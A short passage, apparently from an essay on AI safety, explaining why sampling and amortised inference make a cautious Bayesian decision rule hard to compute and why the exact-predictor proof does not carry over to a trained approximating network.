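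Computation is the most obvious obstacle to using a cautious rule. A modest number of sampled hypotheses is enough to estimate an average, but a cautious rule depends on unlikely hypotheses, which a sample can easily miss. If a dangerous hypothesis has 0.1% of the posterior probability, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. A practical system would need to search for such hypotheses, or train a network to approximate the posterior, which is called amortised inference. The amortised posteriors that Mittal, Bengio and colleagues tested were far from exact even on small problems with a known prior.

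A network trained to approximate the posterior is also a fitted function. Bengio and colleagues argue that its answers should approach the exact posterior with more computation. More training can correct its answers to the training questions, but on questions unlike any of those, it could still assign high probability to a wrong answer, and the proof for an exact Bayesian predictor wouldn't apply to it.
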